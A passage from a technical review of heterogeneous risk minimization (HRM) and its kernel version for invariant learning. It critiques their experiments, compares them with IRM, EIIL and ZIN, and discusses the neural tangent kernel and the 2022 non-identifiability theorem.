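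They tested each method in ten environments with r between −3 and 3. IRM received the true environment labels, and the other methods received none. One-pass HRM stops after a single iteration. The table gives results averaged over ten runs, both for 10 features with one subject to selection and for 40 features with four subject to selection.

| Method | 10 features: mean error | 10 features: worst error | 40 features: mean error | 40 features: worst error |
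|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.528 | 0.719 |
| DRO | 0.512 | 0.625 | 0.555 | 0.758 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 | 0.542 | 0.727 |
| IRM with true labels | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| One-pass HRM | 0.488 | 0.577 | 0.477 | 0.553 |
| HRM | 0.449 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.482 |

The worst error is more informative than the mean, because the correlation from training still holds in the test environments with positive r and helps ERM there. With 10 features, HRM's worst error was 0.143 lower than ERM's. A single pass lowered it by only 0.031, so most of the improvement came from repeating the loop. This is the best evidence in the paper for the claimed feedback. However, the published code also raises the penalty weights by 5% after every iteration, so they are 22% higher by the fifth, which may account for a little of the difference.

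HRM's worst error hardly changed when the spurious correlation grew stronger. It was 0.462 at r = 1.5 and 0.463 at r = 2.3, while ERM's rose from 0.524 to 0.690. Liu and colleagues also increased the dataset from 1,000 to 4,000 points while keeping the minority at 100 points, so the minority's share fell from 10% to 2.5%. ERM's worst error rose from 0.530 to 0.687 as the majority grew, and HRM's stayed at about 0.46. HRM's error varied more across test environments when selection affected five of the ten features. Its standard deviation increased from 0.011 to 0.057, and IRM's from 0.015 to 0.061.

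With 10 features, HRM's lead over IRM is only 0.007 in both mean and worst error. Liu and colleagues report how much the error varies between test environments but not between runs, so it is hard to tell whether such a small gap is due to chance. Their appendix also gives HRM's mean error for this setting as 0.447 instead of 0.449. Still, the result shows that HRM can do about as well without environment labels as IRM does with them, at least on data built to suit HRM. With 40 features, the lead is larger, at 0.035 in mean error and 0.058 in worst error.

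### Simulations where the target influences the features

In the second simulation, the variant features Ψ are effects of Y. Each is a multiple of Y plus noise, and the size of the noise depends on which of several groups the point's invariant features come from. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in some groups, where Ψ predicts Y almost exactly, and as high as 15 in others, where Ψ is nearly useless. The environments mix these groups in different proportions. The first three are for training and the other seven for testing.

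As in the regression example in the first section, Ψ contains Y's noise, so even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would use Ψ. This makes the problem harder for ERM than selection bias does. Because of the noise in Y, a predictor restricted to Φ can't achieve an error much below 0.3.

With nine invariant features and one variant feature, the errors were:

| Method | First training environment | Last training environment | First test environment | Last test environment |
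|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 | 0.376 | 0.419 | 0.689 |
| EIIL | 0.075 | 0.349 | 0.485 | 1.884 |
| IRM with true labels | 0.306 | 0.325 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| One-pass HRM | 1.060 | 1.112 | 1.130 | 1.430 |
| HRM | 0.317 | 0.322 | 0.318 | 0.320 |

HRM's error is almost the same in every environment and close to 0.3, the limit for predictors that use only Φ, as expected if the model ignores Ψ. This makes it slightly less accurate than ERM in the first training environment. EIIL's error of 0.075 in that environment is far below the limit, so its model must rely on Ψ. When Ψ becomes uninformative, EIIL does much worse than ERM.

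One-pass HRM has more than three times the error of ERM in the first training environment. The first pass probably closed the gates on some invariant features that the model needed, since clustering can make them look variant, and later passes reopened them. Relying on Ψ can't explain the error, because Ψ is most useful in that environment.

One-pass HRM did better when there were five features of each kind. Its error rose from 0.455 in the first environment to 0.533 in the last, compared with 0.316 to 0.335 for full HRM, 0.287 to 0.504 for IRM and 0.238 to 0.980 for ERM. In this case, a single pass gave fairly stable predictions, and the later iterations mainly made them more accurate.

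### Three tests on real data

Liu and colleagues also tested HRM on three real datasets and published the results as charts, not tables. They report that HRM performed best in 16 of 18 test environments. That total matches the sum of five settings in the insurance test, five periods of house construction, and the eight demographic groups in the income test that were absent from the training data.

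The first dataset is used to predict whether a person will buy car insurance, from information such as the age of the vehicle, past damage and the annual premium. The data are real, but the experimenters created the shift by selecting people so that sex correlated with buying insurance in the training data and the correlation was reversed in the test data. They repeated this with five strengths of correlation. For IRM, they divided the training data into three environments, two with a strong positive correlation and one with a negative correlation.

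The second test uses Adult, a standard dataset of personal details, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex and race divide the people into ten environments. The training set has only 693 people from one environment and 200 from another. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) mentions in a footnote that later work has criticized the dataset, including its choice of income threshold.

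In the third test, the methods predicted house prices in King County, Washington, from 17 features such as number of bedrooms, floor area and year of construction. Liu and colleagues split the houses by year built into six periods of about two decades each, from 1900 to 2015. They trained every method on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested it on the other five periods. For IRM, they split the training houses into two environments, one for each decade.

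They justify this split by arguing that the relationship between a house's features and its price may change over time. But the year built is not the year of sale. All 21,613 sales took place between May 2014 and May 2015, according to moderndive's *House Sales in King County, USA*, the documentation for a copy of the dataset in a package for the statistics software R. The test therefore measures whether a model trained on old houses can price newer ones in the same market. This is a real shift, but the test does not show how the model would cope with a changing market.

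The split also puts the test houses far outside the training range of one of the 17 features, the year built. A linear model that learns this feature's coefficient from a range of 20 years has to extrapolate by up to 96 years. A method that dropped the feature would avoid a large source of error, even if its learned environments were meaningless. HRM's result on this dataset is therefore weaker evidence for its clustering than it seems.

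### What beating IRM shows

Liu and colleagues describe the comparison with IRM as unfair to HRM, because IRM received "perfect environment labels". They conclude from HRM's better results that manual labels have limits and that HRM can find useful differences within the data. The experiments don't rule out simpler explanations. HRM uses a different penalty, adds feature gates and, in the published code, refits a plain regression on the selected columns. Any of these could give it an advantage even if its learned environments were worse than the true ones.

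Running HRM's prediction step on the true environments and running IRM on HRM's learned environments would have helped to settle the matter, but the paper reports neither experiment. The follow-up paper on the kernel version, also by Liu and colleagues, omits both too. It compares the kernel version with ERM, DRO, EIIL, HRM and IRM. The first experiment would have been easy to run because the gradient-variance penalty, as described in *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), already takes labeled environments. According to Liu's notes, users can replace HRM's penalty with other methods for multiple environments, as the second experiment would require.

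With 40 features, one-pass HRM had a lower mean error than IRM with true environment labels (0.477 compared with 0.500), though its worst error was slightly higher. One-pass HRM gets its environments from the first clustering on all of X, which Liu and colleagues regard as only a starting point. If these environments are worse than the true ones, the lower mean error must come from the prediction step. Feature gates would plausibly matter most in this setting, where there are many columns to discard and only a small minority environment to learn from.

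A later experiment comes closer to separating the two. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) simulates environments without clustering. Its method gives each training point a random weight that depends only on its features and treats every set of weights as a new environment. It combines these environments with the same soft gates and a penalty on either the size or the variance of the gradients. In simulations similar to the selection-bias test above, both versions had lower mean and worst errors than HRM in all six settings. In the first setting, HRM had a mean error of 0.504 and a worst error of 0.666, compared with 0.418 and 0.623 for random weights with the variance penalty. Peng Cui is a coauthor of both this paper and the HRM paper.

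The gates alone did not explain this success, since a model with gates but no environments had a mean error of 0.577 in the same setting, the same as ERM. Combining gates with an invariance penalty did improve predictions, even though the environments did not correspond to any real sources, so a method of this type can beat ERM without recovering where the data came from. The comparison put HRM at a disadvantage because all the training data came from a single source, which left no hidden mixture to find. He and colleagues also suggest that when a model is too simple, its errors affect how HRM divides the data and then distort the later iterations.

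IRM's performance also depends on which environment labels it receives. Even correct labels may reveal very little about which features are unstable, as when the oldest houses are divided into two decades. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* tested IRM on a version of Adult modified so that sex and race spuriously predicted income, and built IRM's environments to make these correlations differ as much as possible. On the hardest test set, where the correlations reversed, IRM had the highest accuracy, at 78.8%. The paper's own label-free method reached 77.5%, and the kernel version of HRM reached 75.6% in the best five of its ten runs. Liu and colleagues were right that ordinary source labels can limit IRM's performance, but their comparison does not show that learned environments are better than carefully chosen ones.

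### Features have to come in separate columns

Liu and colleagues name the division of columns as a limitation of their method. The clustering step needs the variant features, which the prediction step is designed to discard. If a neural network compressed X into an invariant representation, there would be no simple way to recover what it had discarded. With separate columns, the variant features are the columns the mask excludes. They argue that this simple setting still covers many applications in healthcare, finance and marketing, where the raw variables are informative enough.

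The assumption fails for images, because a single pixel in Colored MNIST carries information about both a digit's shape and its color. It can also fail for tables. If the recorded columns are Φ + Ψ and Φ − Ψ, adding them would recover the invariant feature, but a mask can only keep or reject each column, and both contain Ψ. In the follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing the columns of a similar selection-bias simulation with a random rotation. HRM's mean error rose from 3.90 to 4.80, while the mean error of IRM with true labels changed little, from 4.54 to 4.48.

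## The kernel version of late 2021

In October 2021, Liu and colleagues published KerHRM, a kernel version of HRM. It also appeared at the NeurIPS conference, under the title *Integrated Latent Heterogeneity and Invariance Learning in Kernel Space*. KerHRM is meant for data such as images, where every input column carries both invariant and variant information. It still alternates between clustering and prediction, but it learns a direction in a larger feature space instead of a mask over columns. The features come from an untrained neural network.

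### Why a trained network's own features don't help

A mask over pixels can't separate a digit's shape from its color. An obvious remedy is to turn the image into features with a neural network first, then run HRM on the network's last hidden layer.

Liu and colleagues explain in their appendix why this fails. Training discards whatever the network doesn't need for its predictions. If the prediction step succeeds on Colored MNIST, a red 3 and a green 3 end up with nearly the same values in the last layer, so the next clustering step can't separate them by color. A network trained with ERM may instead keep mostly color rather than shape. The loop needs features that contain both kinds of information and that don't change as the model improves.

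### How a network can behave like a linear regression

Take a network f with p parameters, collected in a vector w, and let w₀ be their random starting values. As long as the parameters stay close to w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀).

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, at their starting values. It has p entries, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the output for x changes as that parameter grows. Training changes only w, which enters the formula linearly, so training the approximate model is a linear regression with g(x) as the inputs and w − w₀ as the coefficients. The g(x) are called neural tangent features. They can depend on x in a very nonlinear way, so the regression can still express complicated functions of an image.

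The approximation is close when training changes the parameters only slightly, but it can be poor when they change a lot. For example, let a network's output be a·tanh(bx), with a and b both starting at 1. For x = 1, the output is 0.762, and the two gradient features are 0.762 (for a) and 0.420 (for b). If training raises both parameters to 1.1, the true output is 0.881 and the approximation gives 0.880. If training raises only b, to 3, the true output is 0.995 and the approximation gives 1.60.

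Whether large networks stay in the range where the approximation works depends partly on their width. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the product

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′),

which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. They proved that K approaches a fixed function as the layers become infinitely wide, and that it then stays constant during training. A survey also titled *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) introduces the result with a network that has one hidden layer of n units. With suitable scaling, K is an average of n terms, one for each unit, so the random starting values matter less and less as n grows. Each unit also has to move less, because n of them share the work of changing the output.

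Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, at a low enough learning rate, the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. With squared loss, the result of training the linear model has an exact formula, so finding it doesn't require gradient descent. In their experiments, the two models also agreed closely at ordinary widths.

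### One round of KerHRM

KerHRM computes g(x) once for all N training points, at the starting values w₀. This gives a table G with N rows and p columns, which is far too wide for a regression with a few thousand points. A truncated singular value decomposition shortens it:

G ≈ U S Vᵀ.

The decomposition finds the k directions along which the gradient features vary most. Each point is then represented by only k numbers, its row of US, written z(x) below. Liu and colleagues used k between 10 and 25. A coefficient vector θ of length k corresponds to a change in the real network's parameters, through θ = Vᵀ(w − w₀).

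Each round then has three steps:

1. The clustering step fits the same mixture of regressions as HRM, but with kernel regressions on the variant part of z(x). In the first round, the variant part is all of z(x).
2. The prediction step fits a linear regression on z(x), with the penalty on gradient variance across the learned environments. Its coefficients are θ_inv, the invariant direction.
3. KerHRM removes this direction from the features and passes the remainder to the next clustering step:

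z_new = z − (z · θ_inv) θ_inv / ‖θ_inv‖².

The real network makes the final predictions. It trains on the ordinary loss plus a term that depends on the cosine of the angle between θ_inv and the change in the network's weights from w₀. The term is smallest when the two point the same way. Liu and colleagues call this invariant gradient descent. The linear model supplies only a direction, and the network's training determines how far the weights move along it.

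The table G can be very large. A network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units has about 800,000 parameters, so 5,000 images give four billion entries, or 16 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. An implementation can avoid storing the table by working with the 5,000 × 5,000 products K(x, x′), but their number grows with the square of the number of images. Later tests on large pretrained networks did not include KerHRM because of the computing resources it requires.

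### An example in two dimensions

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with data of the form

X = Y(Φ + βₑΨ) + noise.

In this formula, Φ and Ψ are two fixed perpendicular directions, and βₑ is 2 in one environment and −1 in the other. Let Y and the noise in each direction have mean 0 and variance 1. A data point's coordinate along Φ is A = Y + noise, which has the same relationship to Y in both environments. Its coordinate along Ψ is B = βₑY + noise, which rises with Y in the first environment and falls with Y in the second. The recorded columns may be any rotation of A and B, in which case a mask over columns can't separate them.

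The gradient features of a linear model are its inputs, so KerHRM works directly on X when the model is linear. Suppose 90% of the data come from the environment with β = 2. ERM then gives A a weight of 0.28 and B a weight of 0.26. In the environment with β = −1, the ERM predictor has a mean squared error of 1.11, which is worse than always predicting 0. The best predictor that uses only A gives it a weight of 0.5 and has an error of 0.5 in both environments.

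For weights θ₁ on A and θ₂ on B, half the gradient of the loss in an environment is

- 2θ₁ + βθ₂ − 1 for the first weight, and
- βθ₁ + (β² + 1)θ₂ − β for the second.

The penalty is zero if neither line changes with β. The first line requires θ₂ = 0, and the second then reduces to β(θ₁ − 1), which requires θ₁ = 1. The penalty alone therefore gives the weights (1, 0). Their direction is right, but the weight on A is twice what it should be. Koyama and Yamaguchi's example had the same kind of error, which HRM corrects with its gates. KerHRM has no gates, but it passes on only the direction of θ_inv, so the wrong length doesn't matter.

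The example also shows how the loop could improve a poor first clustering. Suppose the first learned environment takes 70% of its points from the source with β = 2 and the second takes 40%. If the sorting doesn't depend on Y or the noise, the penalty is still zero only at (1, 0), but at every other pair of weights it is only 9% as large as with the true environments. With the same λ, the average loss counts for more relative to the penalty, and θ_inv keeps some weight on B. Better clusters strengthen the penalty and turn θ_inv closer to Φ. Real clusters depend on Y, so this describes the best case.

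Better directions also help the clustering. For points with β = 2, a regression on both A and B has a mean squared error of 0.17 if it comes from their own environment and 2.0 if it comes from the other one. If KerHRM has removed A and the regressions use only B, these errors are 0.20 and 4.25. For points with β = −1, the errors are 0.33 and 1.5 with both features, and 0.50 and 2.12 with B alone. Removing A makes the wrong environment's regression fit worse, so the two environments are easier to tell apart.

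### What removing one direction leaves behind

Two theoretical results support the kernel version. The first, an orthogonality property, follows directly from the projection formula. After the projection, the remaining features have no component along θ_inv, so neither do the regressions that the next clustering step fits to them. This property is all the method needs in the two-dimensional example, because removing Φ leaves exactly Ψ.

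With more dimensions, a direction can be orthogonal to θ_inv and still carry invariant information. Suppose two independent invariant features, Φ₁ and Φ₂, have variances 4 and 1, and Y = Φ₁ + Φ₂ + noise. The correct direction is (1, 1). Removing it leaves only the difference Φ₁ − Φ₂, which has a correlation of 0.6 with Φ₁ + Φ₂. KerHRM would treat this difference as variant, although it explains 36% of the predictable variance in Y.

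The correlation would be zero if the two variances were equal, but the reduced features in KerHRM have unequal variances by construction, since the decomposition ranks them by how much they vary. Some invariant information will usually remain. A single direction is enough to predict Y, because a regression has only one set of coefficients, but it isn't enough to remove everything invariant. HRM's mask has an advantage when the columns are separate, since it can remove all the invariant ones in one round.

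The leftover invariant information makes the sources look more alike, as A did in the example. It doesn't create false environments by itself, since it relates to Y in the same way in every source. How much the added similarity matters depends on the data. One direction out of 25 is 4% of the space, and if shape takes up many of the 25, most of what remains after a round could still be shape.

Repeating the loop may or may not remove the rest, depending partly on which of the paper's two versions of the step is used. The formula always projects from the original features, so the clustering always uses k − 1 directions, with only the latest θ_inv removed. A bad direction therefore does no lasting damage. The pseudocode projects from what remained after the previous round, so the removals add up. Five rounds can remove up to five directions, but a bad one may permanently remove variant information.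 In either version, further rounds remove nothing more if the regression keeps returning the same θ_inv.

The second result concerns rate–distortion theory, which studies how far data can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. Fitting HRM's mixture is equivalent to choosing clusters that minimize

I(data point; cluster) + (average squared error) / 2σ².

The first term, the rate, is how much information the cluster label carries about the data point. The second, the distortion, is the error that remains when each point uses its cluster's regression. A larger σ reduces the penalty for errors, which is why it put the minority point in the earlier example into the majority cluster. The equivalence describes what one clustering step optimizes. Because it holds for any features, good or bad, it doesn't show that the next round's features will be better.

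### How far the linear approximation can be trusted

KerHRM relies on the network behaving roughly like its linear approximation, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this behavior lazy training because the parameters hardly move. They show that it depends on the scale of the model's output as well as the model's width, and that scaling up the output can make almost any model lazy if the output starts near zero.

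They also measured how much accuracy is lost in lazy training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a widened version of the image network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearized. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Methods with fixed features unrelated to the network's gradient did better than both linearized networks, at 82.3% and 84.2%. The lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also describe linearized networks as significantly less powerful than fully trained ones.

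The theoretical guarantees require extremely wide networks. The main theorem in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) requires between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ neurons even for small test problems, while the network Liu and colleagues recommend for Colored MNIST has 1,024 hidden units. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the last hidden layer of large but finite networks moves significantly during training, but it still recommends the kernel as a baseline for how such networks perform.

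These objections are weaker against KerHRM than against predicting with a linearized network. KerHRM's linear model only has to separate the sources and find a usable direction, which is much easier on two-color digits than recognizing ten kinds of object. The cosine term is the weak point because it compares movements of parameters, and a movement along θ_inv changes the network's predictions as intended only near w₀. Further away, as with b = 3 in the small network above, the same movement can have a different effect, so a network could keep a high cosine while using color.

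*Lazy vs hasty* (2022) found that ordinary training puts relatively more weight on easy examples than linearized training does, including examples that a spurious feature makes easy. The real network may therefore rely on a shortcut more quickly than the linear model meant to detect it.

### Classification with mixed columns

Liu and colleagues tested KerHRM on two classification problems in which no column is purely invariant. The first uses artificial data in which one block of features follows the label and another follows a spurious attribute. A random rotation then mixes all the columns. The attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other (the setting r₂ = 0.80), but it mostly disagrees with the label at test time.

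The second problem is Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, so a perfect model that uses only shape would reach 80% accuracy. Color agrees with the label in 90% of the training images from one source, 80% from the other, and 10% of the test images. The training set has only 5,000 images. IRM received the true source labels in both problems.

| Method | Scrambled data, test accuracy | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | Estimated share of conflicts decided by shape |
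|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4% | 10.6% | 1% |
| HRM | 48.8% | 28.2% | 26% |
| IRM with true labels | 40.1% | 46.8% | 53% |
| One-pass KerHRM | 61.9% | 29.6% | 28% |
| KerHRM | 69.3% | 64.8% | 78% |

The last column isn't in the paper. I calculated it from the test accuracy, assuming that a model reads every digit correctly and bases its prediction only on shape and color. Under that assumption, shape and color suggest different labels in 74% of the test images. Overall accuracy rises linearly with how often a model follows shape in those images, from 10% if it never does to 80% if it always does. ERM follows color in almost all of them. KerHRM follows shape in about four out of five, so it still uses color to some extent or misreads some of the digits.

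The printed instructions for building this dataset put two steps in the wrong order, coloring each image before flipping some of the labels. Color would then depend on the true digit, and even a model that used only color would score 26% at test, not 10%. ERM's score of 10.6% fits the opposite order, where labels are flipped first and color depends on the recorded label. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* gives the steps in that order.

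KerHRM beat IRM by 29 percentage points on the scrambled data and by 18 on Colored MNIST, even though IRM had the source labels. As with EIIL's result on Colored MNIST, part of the reason may be that the true sources differ less than learned environments can. The small training set probably hurt IRM too. IRM later reached 75.2% on the same kind of data with 50,000 images and environments built to differ as much as possible, so 46.8% is far below the best accuracy achievable with labels.

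On the scrambled data, HRM reaches 48.8% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for ERM. HRM can't separate the two kinds of feature there, but its mask can still help a little by dropping the scrambled columns that happen to contain more of the spurious block. HRM's accuracy is still below the 50% that guessing would give.

### Regression, house prices and the number of clusters

The regression tests use selection bias, as in the HRM paper, with either separate or rotated columns. KerHRM did not do best in every test; plain HRM did when the columns were separate and the selection strength was r = 1.5. HRM's assumption holds in that case, and choosing among a few columns is easier than finding a direction among many gradient features. Rotating the columns removed this advantage. For tables whose columns are meaningful on their own, the simpler HRM may be the better choice.

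Liu and colleagues also reused the King County house price data, again divided by the year each house was built, so the earlier objections to that test apply here too.

Another test varied the number of clusters K from 2 to 5 on data with two true sources, and the results did not depend much on K. This helps because a user who lacks source labels will often not know the number of sources either. It also fits the two-dimensional example, where the groups only had to contain different proportions of the two sources. Splitting one source into two similar groups adds little information but doesn't hide the contrast with the other source. However, the clustering takes longer to converge if K is far from the right number.

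### What repeating the loop adds

On the scrambled data, KerHRM made about five-sixths of its total gain over ERM in one pass, without feedback between the two steps. That single round raised accuracy from ERM's 25.4% to 61.9%, and the remaining rounds added another 7.4 percentage points. One-pass KerHRM also beat the full HRM loop by 13 points, so in this test the new features mattered more than the repetition.

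On Colored MNIST, by contrast, most of the gain came from the feedback in later rounds. One round raised accuracy by 19 points to 29.6%, about the same as HRM and still worse than guessing. The later rounds added 35 points. By the estimate in the table, the one-pass model still followed color in about 72% of conflicts, and the full loop reduced this to about 22%.

The difference is plausible because the first round clusters on all the features. If these already separate the sources reasonably well, the first θ_inv is nearly right and later rounds can improve it only a little. If the first clusters are poor, as they probably are for images, the penalty is weak and the first direction still contains a lot of color. Later rounds can then correct more, provided that the first direction is good enough to build on. That isn't guaranteed, and Liu and colleagues saw cases where performance hardly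 improved from one iteration to the next.

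## The 2022 proof that pooled data do not settle which features are invariant

HRM and KerHRM both try to find the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels alone. In 2022, Lin and colleagues, including HRM coauthor Peng Cui, proved that no method can do this in general, because sources with different invariant features can produce exactly the same pooled data. So when HRM succeeds, it is because the data happen to fit an assumption built into the algorithm.

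### One table with two explanations

Lin and colleagues' example has a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and two features with the same two possible values. In Colored MNIST, these features would be the digit's shape and its color. The pooled data are:

| Shape matches label | Color matches label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
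| No | No | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label in 75% of cases and color in 85%. Two different pairs of environments, each mixed in equal parts, give exactly this table:

| Invariant feature | Shape matches label (environments 1 and 2) | Color matches label (environments 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Color | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

The first row is Colored MNIST. In the second row, color determines the label apart from 15% noise, and shape follows the label more closely in one environment than in the other. Anyone with environment labels can see which percentage changes. Without them, a learning method receives the same data for both rows, and more data of the same kind would not help, so any model it learns is wrong for at least one row.

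Lin and colleagues turned the second row into an image dataset called MCOLOR. In both test sets, the variant feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy on Colored MNIST but 17.8% on MCOLOR, while ERM reached 14.5% on Colored MNIST and 80.1% on MCOLOR. IRM, which received the environment labels, did well on both, with 66.4% and 84.7%.

They did not run HRM on these images, but the table shows what its clustering step would do. With two groups and a small σ, the best fit puts the points where color matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Each group then follows an exact rule, with the label equal to the color in one and opposite to it in the other. Splitting by whether shape matches the label would also give exact rules, but the groups would hold 75% and 25% of the points instead of 85% and 15%, and the more uneven split has the higher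 likelihood. Under the color split, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both groups, so it looks invariant. The prediction step would therefore keep shape and drop color, which is correct for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR.

In this example, HRM treats the feature more closely related to the label as the variant one. This is an instance of HRM's general assumption that variant features differ more between clusters than invariant ones do. The pooled data cannot confirm this assumption.

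### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues define invariant features as the direct causes of Y. Their Theorem 1 extends the example to nearly any data. If the variant features Ψ are related to Y, then some other process generates the same pooled distribution but has different invariant features, which include at least part of Ψ.

The proof relies on the fact that any joint distribution can be factored in more than one order:

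P(Φ, Ψ, Y) = P(Ψ) · P(Y | Ψ) · P(Φ | Y, Ψ).

Read from left to right, the right-hand side describes a way to generate the data, drawing Ψ first, then Y from Ψ, then Φ from both. Here Ψ causes Y, and the original Φ is only a consequence. The proof turns each conditional distribution into a function with random noise by applying the inverse of its cumulative distribution function to a uniform random number. If there are several invariant features, the proof removes only one of them from the invariant set and adds Ψ to the rest.

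The published proof matches the pooled distribution but does not construct the environments. Completing it requires splitting P(Φ | Y, Ψ) into different versions that average to the original, as 80% and 70% average to 75% in the example. This is possible whenever Y and Ψ do not completely determine Φ.

The theorem is consistent with Liu and colleagues' stated assumptions, under which the noise in Y is independent of all of X. Neither row of the example meets that condition, because the variant feature copies the label, including its noise. When the condition holds, the invariant features can be identified from pooled data, but ERM can then find them too (see the first section). The impossibility result applies to the harder cases, in which ERM would use Ψ even with unlimited data.

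A weaker condition, that the noise is additive and independent of Φ alone, would exclude some but not all of the reversed processes. For example, if the pooled variables are jointly Gaussian, the reversed process also has additive, independent noise.

### Groups that depend on the outcome

A second objection applies even when HRM has identified Φ correctly. HRM's clusters depend on Y as well as Ψ, so they can select on the outcome the model has to predict.

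Suppose Φ and the noise are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, Y = Φ + noise, and Ψ is independent of both. All the data come from one source, so there are no environments to find, but HRM still has to produce K groups. If K is 2 and HRM clusters on Ψ alone, Ψ doesn't help predict Y, so the two regressions become constants, one high and one low. With a small σ, HRM then splits the points by whether Y is above or below zero.

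Points with Φ = 1 have an average Y of 1 in the pooled data, 1.29 in the high group and −0.53 in the low group. P(Y|Φ) therefore looks variant across the groups, although the same mechanism produced every point.

This can pull the prediction step away from the right answer. For a model that predicts Y as θΦ + b, and leaving the gates aside, the penalty on gradient variance across these two groups is

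1.27 · [ (θ − 2)² + b² ].

The penalty is zero at θ = 2, twice the correct weight. Weighting the penalty and the average loss equally gives θ = 1.56, and weighting the penalty more heavily moves θ closer to 2. At θ = 2, the model's squared error is as large as if it always predicted zero. A model without an intercept would avoid the problem in this example, because its gradients are the same in both groups.

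The first round of HRM would probably do less damage. It still clusters on Φ, so the best split separates points with positive noise from points with negative noise. The penalty is then the same for every θ, so it does not push the model away from the correct weight. The problem arises when HRM removes Φ from the clustering, a step meant to improve the environments. KerHRM has the same weakness because it also uses P(Y|Ψ) as the cluster centers.

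When the outcome is a class label, selecting on it produces the unequal label shares described earlier. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each point by its label's share of all the data divided by that label's share of the point's group.

They tested this on handwritten digits with two spurious features, a color and a small black patch. Their method reached 67.5% test accuracy with IRM, but 50.9% without the weights, about the same as ERM's 50.6%. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the weights lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 65.6%. Equal shares are not enough by themselves, since adding the weights to EIIL's groups on the sentence task reduced accuracy from 65.4% to 61.3%.

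Weighting cannot fix the regression example either, because the high group has no low values of Y to upweight. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* instead discourages such groups from forming, using a loss that keeps groups independent of the label.

### What ZIN uses instead, and what its corollary covers

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, assigns data points to environments using only an extra variable Z recorded with each point, such as its time or place. It chooses the assignment that makes the current model look least invariant, while training the model to be accurate and invariant across the resulting environments.

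This works under two main conditions. Once Φ is known, Z must give no further information about Y, and every variant feature's relationship to Y must change across some grouping of the data based on Z. The time a photograph was taken might qualify as Z, but a direct cause or effect of Y would not.

Corollary 1 lists three ways to violate the first condition: the groups may be a one-to-one function of Y, of X and Y together, or of each point's position in the dataset. A one-to-one function always gives different outputs for different inputs, so the group reveals the exact value of Y and leaves nothing to predict. Lin and colleagues count EIIL as an example of the third case because it learns a separate weight for every point.

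The corollary as stated does not cover HRM. HRM puts many points into each of K groups, so a point's group does not reveal its exact Y. The first condition can still fail, as in the regression example, where the group reveals the sign of Y even when Φ is known. The corollary also concerns ZIN's training objective, which searches for the most damaging grouping, while HRM chooses its groups by a different criterion. The result therefore gives reason to doubt HRM but does not prove that it fails.

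An experiment with ZIN gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when the groups depend on the outcome. In a simulation where the reliability of Ψ depended on location, ZIN reached 78.8% mean accuracy and 77.2% in the worst test environment when Z was the relevant coordinate. Using X and Y as Z lowered these figures to 71.1% and 58.9%, still much better than ordinary training (ERM), which reached 56.2% and 16.6%.

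### How HRM did in the reruns

Lin and colleagues also ran HRM on two problems of their own. The first was a simulated two-class classification task with one invariant feature and one variant feature. The invariant feature predicted the label with the same reliability throughout, either 80% or 90%. The variant feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the training period, and 70%, 80% or 90% of the time in the second half. Combining the two invariant rates with the three second-half rates gives six settings. In the test environments, the variant feature matched the label between 10% and 99.9% of the time.

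The second problem was predicting house prices, with training houses built between 1900 and 1950 and test houses built between 1950 and 2000. Lin and colleagues normalized prices within each construction year, which removes the average trend in price across years. ZIN's extra variable was the time index in the simulation and the year built in the house price problem.

| Method | Simulation: mean accuracy | Simulation: worst accuracy | Houses: mean squared error | Houses: worst squared error |
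|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53–75% | 8–57% | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| EIIL | 38–70% | 17–59% | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| HRM | 50% | 50% | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| IRM with environment labels | 74–88% | 65–85% | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| ZIN | 74–87% | 65–85% | 0.334 | 0.482 |

HRM's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of 50%, the same as guessing, in every setting. This was also true in six more settings where the variant feature's reliability depended on place instead of time. Lin and colleagues concluded that HRM "does not learn a useful model" for this task, but they did not investigate why. If HRM's clusters separated the two labels, the invariant feature would look variant, and HRM could discard every feature. Poor tuning could have the same effect, given how sensitive HRM is to the weight of its penalty. The appendix gives training schedules for ERM, IRM, ZIN and EIIL on the simulated data, but not for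 HRM.

A result this uniform looks more like a breakdown than a gradual loss of accuracy. It is strong evidence that HRM does not work on a simple classification problem without careful tuning, but weaker evidence about what such tuning could achieve. Worst-case accuracy is also a limited measure here, since HRM's guesses beat ERM's worst result in five of the six settings.

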